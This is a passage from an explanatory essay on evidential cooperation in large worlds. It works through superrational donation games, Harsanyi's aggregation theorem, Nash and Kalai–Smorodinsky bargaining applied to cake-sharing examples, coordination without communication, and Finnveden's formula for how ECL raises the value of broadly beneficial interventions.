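Oesterheld illustrates this with a *donation circle* of six players. Each player can answer C to give $5 to the next player in the circle, or D to keep $2 for herself. Nobody can repay the person who helps her. If all six give the same answer, each gets $5 from C or $2 from D, so a player who is sure the others will answer as she does should answer C. If she is less sure, she should still answer C if doing so raises the probability that the player before her answers C by more than 40 percentage points, since 40% of $5 is $2.

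If the game ran for many rounds, players who considered only the causal effects of their choices might cooperate too. Each could copy what the player before her did in the last round, so a defection would travel around the circle and eventually harm the defector. But this fails if even one player doesn't pass the defection on, and a longer circle has more players who might not. A superrational player needs only her own choice to be evidence about the choice of the one player who can help her, however long the circle is.

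The *donation ladder* is the same game played along a long list instead of a circle. Each player can help only the next one down, so the first player gets no help and the last has nobody to help. No favour can return to the person who did it, however often they play. But if there are 100 players, all certain to answer alike, and none of them knows her place on the list, each has a 99% chance of having someone above her. She can therefore expect $4.95 if she chooses C and $2 if she chooses D.

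The players lose this advantage if they learn their positions. No. 1 knows that nobody can help her, so she answers D. No. 2 works this out and sees that his own answer can't get him anything either, so he answers D too, and so on down the list. No. 42 answers D only because he has thought about the 41 players ahead of him. Oesterheld suggests that people far down the list might do better not to think about No. 1 and to assume that the player just above them will choose as they do. This is hard for anyone who has already seen the argument. An updateless player, who keeps to the plan she would have made before she saw her number, answers C in any position, even at No. 1, where it costs her $2 for certain.

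Differences in power can put agents on a ladder of this kind. Oesterheld imagines the leader of a civilisation that comes across a far more primitive one, which could never retaliate or return a favour. Her advisers want to destroy it and take its resources. But the leader doesn't know whether hers is the strongest civilisation around. Sparing the weaker one would be evidence that stronger civilisations, which reason as hers does, will spare hers. Civilisations might even have a reason to hide their strength, because one that knew it was the strongest would be in the position of No. 1.

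Those two civilisations can meet, whereas in ECL the parties never do. Another of Oesterheld's characters, Luca, is in a situation closer to ECL. He cares only about conscious experience, which he believes computation alone can't produce. He also believes that some universes consist of nothing but computation. In his view, nothing that happens in them matters, so their inhabitants can't do anything for him. But they do care about what happens in his universe, and he has found that he can give them what they want with few resources.

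Oesterheld thinks Luca should help. Other agents, including some whom Luca can't help, can promote his values while giving up little, and his choice is evidence about theirs. This reason applies only if Luca thinks such agents exist. If he were sure that nobody could help him, only updatelessness would give him a reason to help.

### Cooperators and free riders

An agent needn't expect anything back from those she helps, but Oesterheld holds that she can still leave out agents who don't cooperate superrationally at all. Leaving them out is evidence that other cooperators do the same, which doesn't harm her because she is a cooperator herself.

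An agent qualifies for help because of how she reasons, even if she can't do anything for the agents who help her. Oesterheld considers universes whose laws of physics are so simple that their inhabitants have no reason to suspect that other universes exist. They might accept superrationality but apply it only among themselves. He thinks that the inhabitants of more complicated universes should still help them. These better-informed agents may also have never thought of some value systems, and they would like the agents who hold those values to be just as generous.

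It is hard to tell from Earth who the cooperators are. Nguyen and Aldred describe them as some subset of the naturally evolved civilisations and artificial superintelligences that exist anywhere. Nguyen and Aldred hope that even a narrow subset would have values typical of a larger group that is easier to study, such as all evolved civilisations and their digital descendants.

Many agents will benefit from this cooperation without contributing anything. Oesterheld supposes that 99.99% of all agents are uncorrelated with us in superrational cooperation. If the remaining 0.01% is a billion agents, and our helping makes each of them one percentage point more likely to help, we can expect 10 million more helpers, however many free riders there are. In ordinary cooperation, people have to punish free riders, or others will be tempted to join them. Here nobody can see who contributes, and an agent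 has reason to help because her choice is evidence of what agents who think like her will choose.

Free riders could still cause another problem. If an agent can't tell them from cooperators and spreads her help at random over the whole population, only one gift in 10,000 reaches a cooperator. In the symmetric case, helping is then worthwhile only if k × b_other is more than 10,000 times b_u, which is true of few opportunities. But under ECL, an agent helps by promoting values, which many agents can share. Creating more art in our galaxy benefits every agent who wants more art to exist anywhere, and it takes no more resources if most of those agents are free riders. The help is wasted if it serves values that hardly any cooperator holds, so a cooperator needs at least a rough idea of what other cooperators want.

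Correlation also varies in strength. If two agents are each 80% likely to match the other's choice, the benefit of helping must be more than 5/3 of what the helper gives up. If they are certain to match, the benefit only has to be greater than what the helper gives up. An agent therefore has more reason to help those whose choices are closely correlated with her own, though Oesterheld leaves open whether this holds in larger networks. When one agent's choice is evidence about another's but not the reverse, as in the chain of Alice, Bob and Carol, Nguyen and Aldred tentatively agree that Alice should help the person whose choice is evidence about hers.

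### Exceptions and cheating

If agents who think alike choose alike, an agent who looks for a rule that everyone could follow but that favours itself should expect the others to do the same. Dennis's attempt to have everyone except himself cooperate failed because each of the other players could make the same exception for themselves. To work out what his choice is evidence of, he has to describe it by the reasons that led him to it, and those reasons would apply to anyone in his place.

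It isn't always clear how to do this. Oesterheld compares it to finding the maxim behind an act in Kant's ethics, where one asks whether everybody could act on the same principle. Nobody has a precise method for that either. But he thinks the question about correlations has a right answer, which a full theory of rational belief and choice would supply.

A cleverer player than Dennis might try to exclude a whole class of cooperators, such as those who are weak or have unusual values. Oesterheld considers this risky because an agent who looks for ways to exclude others has evidence that others are looking for ways to exclude her. He endorses excluding only agents who don't cooperate at all.

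But agents can sometimes gain by excluding others. Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* describes a game with three players, i, j and k, who each have a button. If i presses, i and k lose $1 each and j gains $3. If j presses, j and k lose $1 each and i gains $3. If k presses, k loses $1 and the other two gain $1 each. The players can also send each other money.

| Who presses | i gets | j gets | k gets | Total |
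|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| i and j | $2 | $2 | −$2 | $2 |
| Everyone | $3 | $3 | −$3 | $3 |

If i and j leave k out, they can have $2 each. A deal that gave them at least as much, and left k no worse off than if nobody pressed, would need a total of $4, but the three players can make only $3 between them. So i may reason that excluding k is evidence that j will exclude k too, which is all i wants. Finnveden thinks k's exclusion is the more likely outcome, unless the game is part of a wider setting where treating people fairly matters.

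Dennis's rule fails because it leaves him worse off when others adopt their own versions of it, whereas the rule that i follows works better when j adopts it. So superrational reasoning doesn't by itself guarantee that every cooperator gains. If the players had to choose before they knew which of them would be k, they would prefer that everyone press, because each could then expect $1, compared with about 67 cents (a third of $2) with exclusion. Oesterheld's warning therefore applies most strongly to agents who know little about their own position, and humans know very little about theirs in the universe as a whole.

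Another way to get more than one's share is to promise help and not give it. In ordinary cooperation, this works if nobody notices. ECL doesn't invite this kind of cheating, even though distant agents can't notice anything we do, because an agent's reason to help doesn't depend on being noticed. If she cheats in secret, that is evidence that others like her are doing the same.

The same goes for helping half-heartedly. Take the symmetric case with k = 1, b_u = 1 and b_other = 3, and let each agent devote a fraction x of her effort to others. If everyone chooses the same fraction, each gets 3x + (1 − x), or 1 + 2x. Each therefore gets 1 unit if they all devote none of their effort to others, 2 if they devote half and 3 if they devote all of it. Under these conditions, if any helping is worthwhile, full effort is best.

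Oesterheld warns against "compartmentalized good will", meaning talking a lot about cooperation without really trying to benefit anyone. Time spent worrying about how distant agents might cheat is also wasted, and is evidence that they are wasting theirs. Nguyen and Aldred apply the point to attempts to get advanced AI systems to take part in ECL. A civilisation that makes only a superficial attempt has evidence that similar civilisations do the same. This holds even for an agent who feels that her excuse for slacking is hers alone, because the others have excuses too.

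### A common goal

Outside thought experiments, agents in different parts of the universe rarely face the same choice. One may be able to relieve suffering with few resources, while another is good at producing art, so it's unclear what would count as doing the same thing.

Finnveden responds by thinking of actions more abstractly. A decision to build a concert hall may have no counterpart in another galaxy, but agents anywhere can decide to be more inclined to promote the values of others with whom they are plausibly correlated. It's easier to believe that such general choices are correlated, though an agent still needs to know how far to go in helping.

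Oesterheld proposes that all cooperators adopt one *compromise utility function* and that each maximises it where she is. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, so that an agent prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected number. To work out what form the compromise should take, he assumes only that it must rank gamble P at least as high as gamble Q if every cooperator likes P at least as much as Q.

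The assumption covers only cases in which nobody objects. Even so, it determines the form of the compromise almost completely. According to *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem*, which the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955, the compromise must be equivalent to a weighted sum

u* = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ,

where u₁ to uₙ are the cooperators' utility functions and the weights λ₁ to λₙ are zero or more. Harsanyi's own proof contained an error, but later authors found correct ones.

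The assumption rules out other ways of combining values, such as scoring each outcome by how the worse-off cooperator does. Suppose two cooperators can either have 0.4 units each for certain or toss a coin for a single unit. Both prefer the coin toss, which is worth an expected 0.5 units to each. But one of them always ends up with nothing after the toss, so under this rule the toss scores 0 and the certain option scores 0.4, and the option neither prefers wins. With an equally weighted sum, the toss scores 1 and the certain option 0.8, so the option both prefer wins.

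The theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be. An agent who gave her own values a weight of 1 and everyone else's a weight of 0 would satisfy the assumption, so the theorem alone gives her no reason to help anybody else. Her reason to help has to come from the correlation between her choice and the choices of others. Finding weights that all of these agents would have reason to accept is a further problem.

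But they do need to use the *same* weights. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* proves that if cooperators use different ones, they generally miss an outcome that would be better for all of them. Suppose a suffering reducer and an art lover each give their own values three times the weight of the other's. The suffering reducer keeps helping until one more unit of her own goal would cost her three units of art. The art lover stops at the mirror image of that point. If each now goes slightly further, the first gives up 1 unit of suffering reduction to produce about 3 of art, and the second gives up 1 unit of art to produce about 3 of suffering reduction. Each goal gains about 2 units. Such exchanges remain possible until both use the same weights. (The proof requires that the agents can trade off one goal against another smoothly. If their options jump from one point to the next,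 slightly different weights may lead to the same choice.)

### Acting without coordination

The agents can't discuss who should do what, so a plan that depends on everyone playing a particular part could go badly wrong. Oesterheld shows that they don't need such a plan if their utility functions *decompose additively*. This means that one can write agent i's utility as a sum with one term for each agent's action:

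uᵢ(a₁, …, aₙ) = uᵢ,₁(a₁) + uᵢ,₂(a₂) + … + uᵢ,ₙ(aₙ).

The term uᵢ,ⱼ(aⱼ) is how much good agent j's action does by i's values, and it is the same whatever the other agents do. If every cooperator's utility function has this form, then so does any weighted sum of them. Agent j's part of the compromise is

λ₁u₁,ⱼ(aⱼ) + λ₂u₂,ⱼ(aⱼ) + … + λₙuₙ,ⱼ(aⱼ).

This depends only on her own action, aⱼ. She can choose whatever scores highest on it and ignore what the others are up to.

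The assumption of additive decomposition would often be false on Earth, because people's actions interfere with each other. For example, whether it's a good idea to drive on the left depends on which side everyone else drives on. Actions in separate universes don't interfere with each other, so the assumption is more plausible there. It holds for total utilitarians, because they count a gain in welfare the same whatever happens elsewhere.

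The assumption fails for values about the universe as a whole. Oesterheld imagines an agent who wants at least one proof or disproof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, to exist somewhere, and who doesn't care about any further ones. How much a mathematician on Earth can help this agent depends on whether anyone in another galaxy is already working on the problem. The assumption also fails for average utilitarians and for anyone who considers a good less valuable the more of it there is anywhere in the universe.

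In these cases the compromise utility function determines which outcome the agents should aim for, but not who should bring it about. If every civilisation works on the Riemann hypothesis, nearly all of them waste their time, and if none does, the hypothesis goes unproved. They can do better by each deciding at random whether to try. Suppose a million civilisations could each find a proof if they tried, and each tries with a probability of 1 in 100,000. About ten will then try, and the chance that nobody does is less than 0.01%.

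Randomising works less well when an exact number of agents has to act. In a game that Oesterheld adapts from Hofstadter, 20 people who can't communicate each decide whether to send a telegram. If exactly five do, each of the five wins a billion dollars, and otherwise nobody wins anything. Their best strategy is for each to send one with probability 1/4, which succeeds about 20% of the time. If each player had a different number from 1 to 20, they could succeed every time by all following the rule that numbers 1 to 5 send a telegram. But they would have to pick the same rule independently, and civilisations that know nothing of each other's conventions have few obvious rules to pick from.

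Coordination matters even to a total utilitarian, whose own values don't require it, because the compromise contains the values of every cooperator, including those who want a single proof. If she leaves their values out because they are inconvenient, she has evidence that others will find reasons to leave out hers.

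## How should gains be shared when agents differ in power, values and knowledge?

Cooperators can agree to maximise a weighted sum of their utility functions without knowing which weights to use, since Harsanyi's theorem allows any. Equal treatment is the obvious answer when their situations are all alike, but Oesterheld uses a game about cake to show that it soon stops being obvious once their situations differ.

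Three players reason alike about strange problems and know each other's tastes, but they can't communicate. Each can send the others any part of her cake once, before seeing what they have sent her. A player ends up with s strawberry cakes and v vanilla cakes.

| Player | Starts with | Utility function | Utility if nobody sends anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla | s + 2v | 3 |
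| 2 | 3 vanilla | 4s + v | 3 |
| 3 | 1 strawberry | s + v | 1 |

Sending nothing is the dominant strategy. But if player 1 ended up with one strawberry and two vanilla cakes, player 2 with one strawberry cake, and player 3 with two vanilla cakes, their utilities would rise to 5, 4 and 2.

If player 1 then swapped her strawberry cake for one of player 3's vanilla cakes, her utility would rise to 6, and player 3, who likes both flavours equally, would stay at 2. The three players would then have utilities of 6, 4 and 2. Other divisions would give them 4, 8 and 2, or 4, 4 and 3. Everyone prefers each of these three divisions to keeping her own cake, but player 1 likes the first best, player 2 the second and player 3 the third. They need a rule for choosing, and each has to find it alone.

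### Choosing the weights

Harsanyi himself proposed weighting everyone equally, though for social welfare rather than trade. Someone who didn't yet know which player she would be might well choose this. With equal weights, each flavour goes to whoever gets the most utility from it, so player 2 gets all the strawberry cake and player 1 all the vanilla. They end up with 8 each, while player 3 ends up with 0 and would have done better to keep her cake.

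The result of using equal weights also depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Player 2 makes the same choices whether her utility function is 4s + v or 400s + 100v, because only the ratio of the coefficients matters. But if the sum uses the second function, she gets all six cakes.

*Range normalisation* sets the units by giving each agent's worst outcome a value of 0 and her best a value of 1. It doesn't work for values that have no best or worst outcome. In the cake game, getting all six cakes is worth 10 to player 1, 12 to player 2 and 6 to player 3. Dividing each player's values by her number changes the weights but not the result, and player 3 still gets nothing.

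Oesterheld illustrates the same problem with a compromise between a millionaire and a beggar who want different things. The millionaire spends half her money on the beggar's wishes and gets very little back. Even with equal wealth, the result can be unfair. Suppose one agent cares mostly about a state of the world that is hardly ever attainable, while another sees every outcome as either good or bad, and most decisions affect which she gets. If each agent's values are scaled from 0 to 1, which is called range normalisation, the second agent nearly always has more at stake, so the compromise nearly always serves her. She might favour range normalisation for that reason, but then her choice would give her little evidence about what agents who lose from it will choose.

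*Variance normalisation* scales the utility functions so that they all have the same variance across the possible outcomes. Owen Cotton-Barratt showed that, under certain assumptions, only this method gives every participant the same voting power, and Oesterheld considers it promising. It requires an estimate of how likely each outcome is. If each cake is equally likely to go to any of the three players, the method again gives player 3 nothing.

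In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein rejects variance normalisation because it can leave a cooperator worse off than no compromise would. In his example, the method has one player give up 1 unit so that the other gains 3. But the first player already gets her best possible result without a compromise, so no rule could give her a reason to join. The cake game is a better test, because everyone could gain from a deal and the method still fails player 3.

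Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem. Unless there is a tie, maximizing a weighted sum gives all of each flavour to one player, so with two flavours and three players, at least one player gets nothing. Weights of 2, 1 and 4 do produce ties. The divisions that give the players 6, 4 and 2, or 4, 8 and 2, or 4, 4 and 3 all score 24, but so does giving player 3 all the cake or none of it.

This happens because each extra slice is worth as much as the last. If players valued each extra slice less, maximizing a weighted sum would more often divide the cake among them. Oesterheld suspects that suitable weights exist when small changes in the weights only slightly change what players expect to get.

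### Equal gains

Oesterheld's own criterion is that everyone should expect the same gain from the compromise. In the cake game, a division that raises each player's utility by about 1.57 would satisfy it. The division also depends on the units. Doubling the numbers in player 2's utility function reduces her share from 1.14 strawberry cakes to 0.96. But under this criterion a bad choice of units only affects who gains most, whereas with an equally weighted sum it can make a player lose everything she had.

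It's less clear what the gain should be measured against. An agent whose values are common among the cooperators may benefit from their compromise even if she stays out, so she might gain nothing by joining. Oesterheld suggests making the gains proportional to the resources each value system contributes. One possible model is the Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much each participant adds to what the group achieves.

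The weights may also depend on what the agents know when they choose them. In another of Oesterheld's examples, two agents will each get two buttons tomorrow that control a distant cake machine. One button sends some cake to the agent who presses it, and the other sends 20% more to the other agent. Each agent can press only one. The machine makes either strawberry or vanilla cake, but the agents don't yet know which. Agent 1 likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and agent 2 the reverse. Suppose the two flavours are equally likely and the first button sends one cake.

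| Policy | Agent 1 if the machine makes vanilla | Agent 2 if the machine makes vanilla | Each agent's expectation beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both send cake to themselves | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Both send cake to the other | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Both send cake to whoever likes the flavour more | 0 | 4.4 | 2.2 |

Before they know the flavour, both agents prefer the third policy. Once they learn that the machine makes vanilla, agent 1 has nothing to gain from that policy. A compromise reached then would give her preferences more weight, and each agent would send cake to the other. Updateless agents would stick to the third policy, which is better for both of them in expectation.

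Oesterheld doubts that people on Earth will learn much that should change the weights, because they would have to know what opportunities agents have across the whole multiverse. If such information does exist, he thinks cooperators should become updateless before they come across it. But Treutlein points out that even an updateless agent starts with some beliefs and has no reason to join a compromise that looks bad given those beliefs.

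### The Nash bargaining solution

Treutlein proposes choosing an outcome directly and working out the weights afterwards, if they are needed. He treats ECL as a bargaining problem, although nobody bargains. Such a problem consists of the outcomes the players could bring about together and a *disagreement point*, which is what they get without a deal.

The *Nash bargaining solution*, which John Nash published in 1950, is the outcome with the largest product of gains:

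(x₁ − d₁) × (x₂ − d₂) × … × (xₙ − dₙ),

where xᵢ is what player i gets from the deal and dᵢ is what she gets without it. The product is zero if anyone gains nothing, so the rule never leaves a player out when everyone could gain. It doesn't depend on the units either. If we double the numbers in one player's utility function, every product doubles and the same outcome still comes first.

A rival rule, the *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*, gives each player the same fraction of the largest gain she could possibly have made. In the cake game, the rules lead to these utilities:

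| Rule | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exchange | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Equal weights, range or variance normalisation | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Equal gains, in the original units | 4.57 | 4.57 | 2.57 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 4.79 | 5.30 | 2.28 |
| Nash | 4.83 | 6.67 | 1.92 |

Treutlein prefers the Nash solution partly because it is the only one that meets four plausible requirements. The deal should waste no possible gains, and it shouldn't depend on the units used to measure payoffs or on how the players are labeled. The fourth requirement, due to Terje Lensberg, is that if some players' payoffs are fixed and the rest renegotiate over what remains, they should reach the same result as before.

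He also thinks the Nash solution deals better with values that many agents share. Suppose two of three players have the same goal, and cooperation creates 1 extra unit to split between that goal and the third player's. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each goal half a unit, while the Nash solution gives the shared goal two thirds because that gain counts once for each player who wants it. This seems to be an advantage, since it would be odd to treat two players as one just because they agree.

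### Beliefs about the other agents

The cake players know what the others want and own. Distant agents don't, so Treutlein adds uncertainty to his model. Each of n players is a civilisation in its own universe. Its *type*, t, consists of its values and its opportunities to help various values. Each player knows her own type and assigns a probability, p(t′ | t), to any other player having type t′. If players of the same type act alike and utilities decompose additively, a player of type t expects

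u(t,t) + (n − 1) × Σ p(t′ | t) × u(t′,t),

where the sum is over all types and u(t′,t) is how much good a player of type t′ does by the values of type t.

The first term is what the player does for her own values in her own universe, and it hardly matters when there are a great many players. The value of the deal to her then depends mainly on how much she expects to gain from other types helping her values, compared with how much she expects to lose from other players of her *own* type helping someone else's. The more common she thinks her own type is, the worse the deal looks to her.

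Treutlein works out how quickly the gains disappear when there are two types, both with equal resources and diminishing returns. Each type believes that its own kind is more common than the other kind. His formulas give the following gains, compared with what each type would get if everyone looked after their own values:

| Chance that another player is of the other type | Gain if utility grows with the square root of resources | Gain if utility grows with the logarithm of resources |
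|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 25% | 5.4% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 9% |

The last column assumes a billion units of resources. Stuart Armstrong had already noticed the pattern in the middle column and called it a "double decrease". An agent who thinks the other type is rare gives it less help and also values its help less. With logarithmic returns, the first few units of help do so much good that the gains fall more slowly as that type gets rarer.

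The gains collapse only when each side believes that its own kind is more common. Rarity alone doesn't cause this. Suppose everyone agrees that three quarters of players are one type and a quarter are the other. In Treutlein's square-root example, the common type's utility then rises from 0.75 to 0.92 and the rare type's from 0.25 to 0.39, which is a larger percentage gain.

These results also apply if the other type is common but rarely reasons as the player does. Treutlein shows that doubting that the other type reasons similarly has the same effect as assigning that type a lower probability. This applies to the suffering reducer, whose choice is much weaker evidence about art lovers than about people who share her goal.

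The model assumes that all players start from the same prior probabilities and know that they do, which is unrealistic for civilisations that have never met. Treutlein says that dropping this assumption could reduce the gains further or break the analysis completely.

### Is cooperation an equilibrium?

Game theorists usually look for a *Nash equilibrium*, in which each player does as well as she can while the others' actions stay fixed. When players live in separate universes and utilities decompose additively, each player in equilibrium serves her own values. This approach leaves out the evidence that ECL relies on, which is the evidence a player's choice gives her about what the others choose.

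The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn proposed an alternative, the *dependency equilibrium*. It is a set of shared beliefs about how the players' actions are correlated. Under those beliefs, any action a player might take has the highest expected utility of all her options, when each option is evaluated on the assumption that she takes it.

Suppose Alice and Bob each get 3 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. If they believe that they will almost certainly act alike, Alice expects about 3 from cooperating and about 1 from defecting, and so does Bob. Cooperation by both is therefore a dependency equilibrium. (If defection had no chance of happening, there would be no way to calculate what it is evidence of. Spohn avoids this by giving it a small probability and letting that shrink towards zero.)

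*What if Alice is uncertain whether she and Bob are decision-entangled?* calculates that Alice should cooperate if she thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that her decision and Bob's are linked. In the paper's example, cooperating lowers her payoff by 1 and raises Bob's by 3 whatever he does, so she needn't guess how he would act if their decisions weren't linked. If a lone defector got 5 instead of 4, the threshold would be between a third and a half, depending on how she expected him to act in that case.

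Cooperation is harder if the players may have different values. In one of Treutlein's games, each player can produce either 2 units for each type or 3 for her own type and none for the other. Both types are equally common, and players of the same type always act alike. With only two players, cooperating yields at most 4 and defecting at least 4.5, so cooperation can't be a dependency equilibrium. With ten other players, everyone gets 22 if both types cooperate and 18 if both defect. By the same calculation, three other players are enough for mutual cooperation to yield more than mutual defection.

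Treutlein also shows, generalising a result of Spohn's, that any outcome at least as good for everyone as the Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. These outcomes include the Nash bargaining solution, every division of the cake that helps all three players, and no cooperation at all. So beliefs that support cooperation can be consistent, but the players can't tell from consistency alone which compromise to choose or whether those beliefs are true.

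### Unequal power and one-sided evidence

A weaker agent can still have something to offer. In an example that Treutlein adapts from Armstrong, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Alice's utility is the total amount spent on her goal. Bob's goal has diminishing returns, so each person who spends r units on it gives him √(2r) units of utility. If each spends only on their own goal, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.16. Under the Nash solution, each spends 1.85 units on Bob's goal and the rest on Alice's, which gives Alice 11.3 and Bob 3.85. Bob gains even though he spends nearly two thirds of his resources on Alice's goal, because the last few units he spent on his own goal added little to his utility.

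But an agent's poverty does limit how much others have reason to give it. Suppose that every dollar given is worth $3 to the recipient, and that each agent's choice to go along with a deal makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to do so. Each will then give up to 1.5 times what the other gives. An agent with $10 who deals with one who has $1 will give at most $1.50.

One agent's choice may be stronger evidence about the other's choice than vice versa. Suppose Alice's acausal influence on Bob is 0.5, Bob's on Alice is only 0.1, and a dollar given is worth g dollars to the recipient. If Alice gives x dollars and Bob gives y, the deal is worthwhile for Alice when 0.5gy > x and for Bob when 0.1gx > y. At g = 3, no deal satisfies both conditions. At g = 10, they can make a deal if Alice gives more than Bob but less than five times as much. Bob has less reason to help because his choice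 is weaker evidence, so Alice has to offer better terms. In general, a deal is possible if the product of the two influences and g² is greater than 1. Weak influence on one side thus rules out deals when the gains from trade are small, but not when they are very large.

Strong agents might also try to make threats. The Nash solution depends on the disagreement point, which is unclear when there are no negotiations to break down. The natural choice is the outcome in which all agents serve their own values, but Nash also studied games in which players choose their fallback actions to improve their bargaining position. In one of Treutlein's examples, two players would get 3 each without a deal, but one can do something that lowers his own payoff by 1 and the other's by 6. If this threat sets the disagreement point, the compromise gives the threatener 4.75 and the victim only 2.5, so the victim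 would have been better off without cooperation. Treutlein thinks threats should matter even less in ECL than in ordinary bargaining, but he leaves open which disagreement point is right.

A subgroup can also split off from a larger deal. Suppose three players would each get 3 on their own. Two of them can get 5 each by helping only each other, while the third can't do much for either. The Nash solution for all three gives the first two 4.33 each and the third 5.67, so the pair would do better to leave her out. Players i and j leave out k in the same way in Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL*.

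Treutlein proves that, if utilities decompose additively, there is always some outcome from which no group can profitably break away. He assumes that a group that leaves must allow for the others reaching the compromise that is worst for it, but not for threats. However, such an outcome may leave someone worse off than if nobody had cooperated. In one game, two players get 5 each from pursuing their separate goals, and a third happens to benefit from both and gets 15. If the first two instead work on a goal they share, they get 8 each, and the third gets only 5 because she no longer benefits from their separate goals.

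### Can agents settle on one rule without talking?

Treutlein thinks the Nash solution could be a *Schelling point*, an option that people choose because it stands out and they expect others to notice it too. It is simple, and it follows from several different sets of requirements and from some models in which players take turns making offers. On Google Scholar, he found more than ten times as many papers on it as on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, though he admits that this may partly reflect Nash's fame and his solution having come first. Its mathematical simplicity seems a better reason to expect aliens to find the same rule than its popularity among human economists.

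A deeper difficulty is that an agent can't know what her choice is evidence of without working out how similar agents would reason in situations that differ from hers. Those agents are trying to work out the same thing about her. Treutlein concludes that she can't settle her beliefs about the others before choosing, because forming those beliefs already involves making choices. Max Daniel, who commented on a draft, connected this to his doubts that ECL has practical implications for humans.

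Agents may not all need the same rule. Suppose player 2 shares out her vanilla cake by the equal-gains rule, while player 3 shares out her strawberry cake by the Nash solution. Player 1 sends her strawberry cake to player 2 under either rule. The players end up with 4.57, 6.67 and 2.05. If players 2 and 3 swap rules, they end up with 4.83, 4.57 and 2.44. In both cases everyone does much better than the 3, 3 and 1 they started with, as they do under any mixture of the equal-gains, Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules.

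Mixing equal weights with other rules is more dangerous. If player 2 weights everyone equally, she sends all her vanilla cake to player 1. Player 3, who has followed the Nash solution and given away two thirds of her only cake, is left with the other third. So it seems more important that agents choose *some* rule under which everyone gains than that they all choose the same rule. Choosing such a rule is easy in the cake game because the players know each other's tastes and holdings exactly. Where agents can trade off goals smoothly, using different rules would also waste some of the gains, because the rules imply different weights.

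### Rules of thumb

No human could calculate a compromise between all the cooperators in the universe. In *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* (2018), Lukas Gloor argues that people should instead use *cooperation heuristics*, simple rules that roughly match the ideal compromise. One such rule is to help other cooperators' values when you can do them a lot of good with little sacrifice, and not to harm them for a small gain. This rule is vague and misses many gains, but it's hard to go badly wrong with it. Oesterheld similarly notes that most people negotiate reasonably well without game theory, and that nobody can formally describe even their own goals.

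Agents who follow the same method may still do different things, because values differ in how common, well known and easy to promote they are, and agents differ in their skills. One agent may do best to work on a project that four value systems support, while another may do best to help a rare value system that she understands well. Gloor warns that an agent's greatest opportunity to help may be neutral or even harmful by her own values. Before taking such an opportunity, she should be especially confident that ECL works and that she has chosen her heuristic carefully.

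Oesterheld suggests giving priority to values that are hard to help whenever a rare opportunity to help them arises, since otherwise the agents who hold them have little reason to join the compromise. This makes Gloor wary of statements such as "intervention X is good for MSR". People who hear this may work on X without asking whether they could do more good elsewhere. Even if everything they do benefits the compromise as a whole, some value systems could end up worse off.

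He worries most about *superrationalizing*, which happens when someone is mistaken about which rule she is following. He imagines the Straightforwardists, whose priorities most other cooperators share, and the Complicatedists, who care little for the popular projects. A Straightforwardist may decide that rough reasoning is good enough and expect everyone else to reason roughly too, which would suit her values. But she finds rough reasoning acceptable only *because* it suits her values, and a Complicatedist doesn't have that reason.

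A Complicatedist can also make a mistake by putting all her effort into a popular project that does nothing for her values, trusting that more diligent cooperators elsewhere will notice when they can help Complicatedism. If she has never checked whether she is well placed to help some other neglected value system, her choice gives her no evidence that anyone else is checking whether they can help hers.

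## How much more is a broadly beneficial intervention worth once ECL counts?

Gloor's rule of thumb is to help other cooperators when you can do them a lot of good with little sacrifice, but it doesn't quantify either. In *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations* (2023), Finnveden roughly estimates how much ECL raises the value of an intervention that benefits many different value systems, relative to one that mainly benefits our own. He was thinking of efforts to make AI systems treat distant civilisations better, but the calculation applies to anything with broad benefits. It doesn't measure how valuable such an intervention was before counting ECL.

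### The exchange rate without ECL

Suppose there are N distant civilisations, each with its own values. Benefiting a civilisation here means benefiting whatever it cares about. We have two options:

- benefit our own universe-wide values by x units, where x is less than 1, or
- benefit the values of one civilisation, picked at random, by 1 unit.

The random pick represents a broad benefit. An intervention that is equally likely to help any civilisation is worth more to us when many civilisations share our goals, and less when we are indifferent to most of their goals.

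Finnveden writes v(i) for our *value overlap* with civilisation i, which is how much we care about a benefit to its values relative to the same benefit to our own. If v(i) is 1, we care equally about both. If it is 0.5, we would be indifferent between benefiting that civilisation for certain and a 50% chance of benefiting one that fully shares our values. The average overlap is

f = [v(1) + v(2) + … + v(N)] / N.

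The random benefit is therefore worth f to us, and the benefit to our own values is worth x. Without ECL, we should choose the benefit to our own values if x is greater than f. Someone whose average overlap is 0.1 would give up at most a tenth of a unit of what she wants so that a random civilisation gets one unit of what it wants.

### Adding the evidence

Now add c(i), our acausal influence on civilisation i. If we benefit our own values, each civilisation becomes more likely, by c(i), to benefit *its* own values by x units. We value that at x × v(i). Over all civilisations, this comes to

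x × Σ c(i)v(i).

If we choose the random benefit, each civilisation becomes more likely, by c(i), to benefit a random civilisation, which is worth f to us. This comes to

f × Σ c(i).

Our own act belongs in both totals too, as one more term with c and v equal to 1, but it is negligible if there are enough civilisations. So we should choose our own values only if

x > f × Σ c(i) / Σ c(i)v(i).

Without ECL, the threshold for x is f. ECL multiplies it by Σ c(i) / Σ c(i)v(i), which is our total influence divided by our influence weighted by value overlap. This multiplier can't be less than 1, because no v(i) is greater than 1.

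A different way of writing it makes it easier to estimate. First, split each c(i) in the numerator into c(i)v(i) and c(i)(1 − v(i)):

multiplier = 1 + Σ c(i)(1 − v(i)) / Σ c(i)v(i).

Then define two averages:

- a = Σ c(i)v(i) / Σ v(i), our average influence on other civilisations, weighted by how far they share our values.
- b = Σ c(i)(1 − v(i)) / Σ (1 − v(i)), the same average weighted by how far they don't.

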